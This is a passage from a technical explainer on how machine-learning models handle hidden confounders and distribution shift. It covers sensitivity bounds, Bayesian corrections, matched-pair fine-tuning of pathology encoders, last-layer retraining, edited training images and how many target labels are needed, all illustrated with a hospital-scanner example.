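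Some assumption is unavoidable, however. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains that, for treatments the data rarely or never contain, no estimator can improve on the trivial range without restricting the hidden mechanisms. The paper limits how fast those mechanisms may vary. The standard estimate also makes an assumption by setting the product of the sensitivity parameters to zero, which was too low for the altered mathematics problems.

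The objection is much stronger against training on a bound than against reporting one. Training commits the developer to a single value of the product, and an overly cautious value makes every prediction worse. In an evaluation, the developer can instead calculate how strong the omitted information would have to be to change a decision. If a hospital can accept an error of 35%, for example, the rule based on the mark is acceptable as long as the product is below about 0.2. People who know the hospitals can then judge whether a hidden variable could plausibly push the product above that limit, as it does in Case B, where the product is more than five times as large.

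### Stating the uncertainty as a probability

A Bayesian approach gives a range of likely labels for each target input, instead of a limit on the average loss. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, do this for a linear model in which the hidden variable influences both the inputs and the errors. With one input, they fit the source data with

Y = βX + K(X − μ) + noise,

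where μ is the average input, β is the causal effect of X, and K captures the part of the relation that is due to the hidden variable. The errors average zero, so the average label is βμ, and this reveals β if μ is not zero. The remaining slope gives K.

Suppose β and K are both 1 and μ is 2. The rule learned in the source is Y = 2X − 2. If the average input in the target is 5 and its variance is unchanged, the right rule is Y = X + (X − 5) = 2X − 5, so direct transfer would make every prediction 3 too high. The correction requires only unlabelled target inputs, but it assumes that the covariance between the input and the hidden error is the same in source and target, and that the hidden error averages zero in both. The second assumption would generally fail if the hidden variable became more or less common, as in Case A.

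If μ is close to zero, the source data determine only the sum of β and K. A slope of 2 could mean that both are 1, or that β is 2 and K is 0, and these two possibilities give different predictions when the average input changes. A standard estimate becomes unstable, while the Bayesian result moves towards the prior, the distribution the researcher assigned to β and K before seeing the data.

In simulations with four sample sizes and three numbers of inputs, the method's intervals contained the true label about as often as intended. García Meixide and Ríos Insua criticise other robust methods as too conservative, and theirs does not prepare for the worst possible target. But it still depends on the user's choice of prior when the data contain little information about the confounder. The researchers chose most of their priors for technical convenience, not to represent real knowledge of the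 problem, so when the prior dominates, the width of an interval depends partly on what was convenient.

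## Collecting data that breaks the link

A developer who cannot recover the hidden variable or bound its effect tightly may still be able to change how the data are collected. Suppose the hospitals in the running example scan every patient twice, once with a scanner that leaves the mark and once with one that does not. Half the patients have the disease, so half the marked scans and half the unmarked scans now show it. Ordinary training on these scans gives the mark no weight, and nobody has to record the type of hospital or suspect that it matters. If each patient can have only one scan, a coin toss can decide which scanner to use. The result is the same on average, because nothing that influences the disease can influence the coin.

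This amounts to carrying out the intervention do(x) in the hospital instead of estimating its result. Like the interventional rule, it doesn't protect against a change in the disease rate, as in Case A, where specialist centres become rare.

Developers seldom control hospitals this closely, but they can collect matched pairs that show the same thing under different conditions, or a small balanced set in which the misleading clue no longer predicts the label. They can also label ordinary examples from the target. This lets the model learn whatever association holds in the target, although it does not break the link between the hidden variable and the input.

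### The same tissue under different scanners

Matched pairs are practical in pathology because a laboratory can scan one glass slide many times. The public PLISM dataset covers 46 types of human tissue. Its makers cut neighbouring thin sections, stained them with 13 protocols and scanned each on seven scanners. The 91 resulting images, one for each combination of stain and scanner, share 16,278 matching locations, so neither stain nor scanner gives any information about the tissue.

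SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, uses these images to fine-tune existing encoders without any diagnoses. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 locations.
2. Compare the tile at one location under the first combination with all 900 tiles under the second.
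3. Adjust the encoder to make the tile from the same location the most similar one.

For location i, the loss is essentially

−log [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ],

where a and b are the representations under the two combinations, s is their cosine similarity, and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. The numerator rewards agreement between two images of the same tissue. The denominator stops the encoder from achieving this by giving every tile the same representation. All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so these can't help to identify the match. In the usual pretraining, they can.

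SPECTRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains added sets of weights that are less than 5% of the encoder's size. The researchers kept versions trained for only 100 to 200 steps.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported similar gains a few months earlier. Its ten encoders rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.87 on PathoROB's robustness index, which measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in the features. However, as the SPECTRA paper points out, the earlier study does not disclose its training objective or how it built its training pairs. Five encoders appear in both studies:

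| Encoder | Before | After SPECTRA | After the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Both methods brought most of these encoders to about 0.9, which means one in ten of the informative neighbours still matches on the centre and not on the tissue. SPECTRA's figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same index to choose which version to keep. The improvement extends to unfamiliar hospitals. Before fine-tuning with the earlier method, Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node tiles formed clusters that partly matched the medical centre and had no relation to cancer. Afterwards the clusters matched cancer fairly well and the centre hardly at all, although the fine-tuning data included none of the five centres.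 The older Phikon encoder improved much less on the same tiles, from 0.01 to 0.24.

Greater robustness did not generally reduce performance on other tasks. SPECTRA raised the average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks for all seven of its encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038, and average performance at predicting gene activity rose slightly. The clearest loss was on a 32-class task built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of encoder and classifier, by an average of 5 points. The SPECTRA paper acknowledges that the encoders may have lost useful biology or may only have stopped using hospital signatures, which help to predict the cancer type in that collection. Putting all of an institution's slides in either the training set or the test set, as Howard and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations, because losing hospital signatures should lower scores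 much less at institutions that are new to the classifier.

Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, also worsened on average for four of SPECTRA's seven encoders. In the earlier study, calibration worsened for five of ten encoders and linear-probe scores fell for four, by up to 1.1 points, although the paper reports "no observed trade-off". Most of these losses are small, but worse calibration matters if a doctor acts on the predicted probability.

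An encoder trained on matched pairs can learn to ignore only the differences that appear within the pairs. PLISM varies the scanner and the stain, but all its tissue comes from one institution, so an encoder cannot learn from it to ignore how another hospital preserves tissue. PLISM also does not capture differences between hospitals' patients, some of which a model should keep.

The pairs are also imperfect. Two scans of one section show exactly the same cells, but two stains require neighbouring sections, which differ slightly, and training treats those real differences as noise. When tested on scanners or stains not used to train SPECTRA, the encoders picked the matching tile out of 256 more than 99% of the time across scanners, but only 88% to 93% of the time across stains.

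### Retraining only the last layer

Small balanced sets became popular through last-layer retraining, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) calls deep feature reweighting. The developer trains a network on all the data as usual, then replaces its final layer with one fitted on a small set in which every combination of label and misleading clue is equally common.

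This can work because the network often learns the right features even when it relies on the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier on bird photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination was 38%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

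Retraining that layer produced these results on four standard datasets:

| Task | Misleading clue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

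The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the clue is useful, so ignoring the clue makes them worse. The method also fails if the encoder never learned the right feature. This happened in an artificial task where the real evidence was a small photograph of a car or truck, but an easily recognised digit always matched the label.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining brought significant gains only when the set used to fit the new layer was better balanced than the training data. The paper varied the balance of both sets while keeping their sizes fixed, and most of the benefit came from the better balance rather than the retraining. Earlier work had seemed to show that the new layer helped even when both sets were equally unbalanced. If that had held, the method would have been very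 useful for unobserved confounders, since nobody would need to know what to balance.

Some methods improve the balance without labels for the clue. Hill and colleagues examine one that uses the first model's mistakes as a proxy for the hidden variable. It weights each example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first model assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.

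In the hospital example, the mistakes are the healthy patients with marked scans and the ill patients with unmarked ones. If each mistake counts 2.85 times, the mark no longer predicts disease. But with the same weights, a bright patch that was real evidence of disease would also stop predicting it, if the patch were as common among ill patients as the mark. The method cannot distinguish a misleading clue from real but imperfect evidence, so the developer still needs some knowledge of which is which.

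The rarest combination also limits balancing by discarding examples. The standard training set of bird photographs has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land, so a balanced subset could contain at most 224 images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the balanced set can become very small when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. If a combination never occurs, the developer has to find or create examples of it.

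### Sixty-four photographs of women

Cohen-Wang and colleagues created their examples by editing photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair in the celebrity collection, where far more women than men are blond. They used an image-editing model on 32 photographs of women, changing blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. The originals and the edited copies made up the 64 training images.

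The editing model sometimes changed skin tone or eye colour too, so the researchers kept only its changes to the hair and blurred the edge of the edited region. The two images in a pair had the same face, age, clothes and background, so none of these could predict hair colour across the set. The researchers needed to know which part of the image determined the label, but they did not have to list the possible confounders. Identifying that part is easy for hair but much harder for a disease whose signs doctors cannot fully specify.

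CLIP fine-tuned on these images was both accurate and much more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the whole collection. The researchers averaged over 64 random sets drawn from 8,000 such pairs, so the result did not depend on a lucky selection. But choosing the training settings required further labelled images, so the total number of labelled images was larger than 64.

Just 64 images were enough because CLIP had already learned to recognise hair colour during pretraining. The researchers set its initial classifier from the phrases "blond" and "non-blond", so the images only had to refine it without introducing a new bias. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they were substantially less accurate even with many more images.

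CLIP also applied what it learned from women to men better than the networks trained from scratch did. The theorem on fine-tuning suggests why this can work, since training on women alone does not change the weights that pretraining gave to features found only in men. This helps only if pretraining left no harmful bias in those weights. If CLIP had already learned to treat men as non-blond, fine-tuning on photographs of women might not have corrected it, just as fine-tuning on data without the yellow square did not remove the bias towards the square.

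An unedited set of 64 women, half of them blond, also gave good results. Editing was more effective, possibly because age or hairstyle can still correlate with hair colour in an unedited set.

If one class contains a larger share of edited images than the other, a model could use traces of the editing to predict the label. For example, if 24% of the original women were blond, as in the full collection, 76% of the blond images in the training set would be edited. Creating equal numbers of edited images in each class would prevent this.

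### How many target labels are enough?

Labelled examples from the target require no theory of what has changed. How many the developer needs before they are more useful than the source data depends mainly on how wrong the source rule is. In the hospital example, the source gives marked scans a 74% chance of disease. If the true rate in the target is p, an estimate from n marked target scans has a smaller expected squared error once

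n > p(1 − p) / (0.74 − p)².

In Case A, where p is 50%, five marked scans are enough. Only 18% of scans have the mark, so the developer would have to label about 28 to get five. In Case B, where the hospitals have swapped scanners and p is 26%, one marked scan is enough. If p were 70%, the developer would need 132 marked scans, because source data remain useful for longer when they are nearly right.

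The source data can still help at that point, because a weighted average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either one. With 50 marked target scans in Case A, the best weight on the source estimate is about 8%, which reduces the expected squared error by a similar percentage. The best weight depends on how wrong the source estimate is, which the developer has to estimate from the same few labels.

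Real classifiers must learn many more quantities. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that, if the way the label arises has changed, source data do not help to learn the new rule. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n target examples, but the number of examples needed also grows with the number of combinations of the label's causes, and ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations. Their main results assume no unobserved confounder, so they give no threshold for the confounded case.

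Source data help less as target examples accumulate, even when the source rule also holds in the target. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) simulated a case where P(Y|X) was the same in source and target. Adding source data greatly reduced the error when there were few target examples, but the reduction shrank as the number of target examples grew. Adding source data made little difference for an input outside their range.

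An encoder trained on source data can still be useful when the source labels no longer are. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Rosenfeld and others in which retraining only the last layer on target data gave strong results. With this approach, the target labels are needed to fit only one layer instead of a whole network.

Checking a model also takes labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers models that predict a set of possible labels, which should contain the true label at a chosen rate for every class. If any kind of shift is possible, source labels and unlabelled target inputs cannot establish that rate. With K classes and a tolerated error of ε, the target labels needed per class grow in proportion to log(K)/ε², so halving ε quadruples them. For a single class and a rate of 90%, a standard calculation gives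 about 140 labels for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 550 for a margin of 2.5.

It may be impossible to collect even a modest number of labelled images for rare classes. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a study of marine species recognition, varies the number of labelled images from a new site between 0 and 100 per class. At one site, three classes have only 14, 17 and 18 training images. A developer who wants 20 per class would use them all and have none left for testing.

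### When the target changes again

A target sample records the association at the time of collection. Suppose the developer retrains the model in Case A, so that it correctly gives marked scans a 50% chance of disease. If specialist centres later become as common as they were in the source, the true rate returns to 74%, and the new model is as wrong as the old one was. If the hospitals also swap scanners, the rate falls to 26%. The developer could not predict either change from the Case A labels.

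A model trained on patients scanned both ways would not need retraining after the scanner swap, because it never used the mark, but it would need correcting if the disease rate changed. Matched pairs and balanced sets are therefore a good choice when what a clue predicts is likely to keep changing. Collecting target samples makes more sense if the setting will stay stable long enough to justify labelling them.

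A developer who uses a target sample has to keep collecting labels to check whether the setting is still stable. If nothing had changed, the share with disease in 50 new marked scans would usually be within 14 percentage points of 50%, so a return to 74% would probably be noticeable, but a change of 4 points would not.
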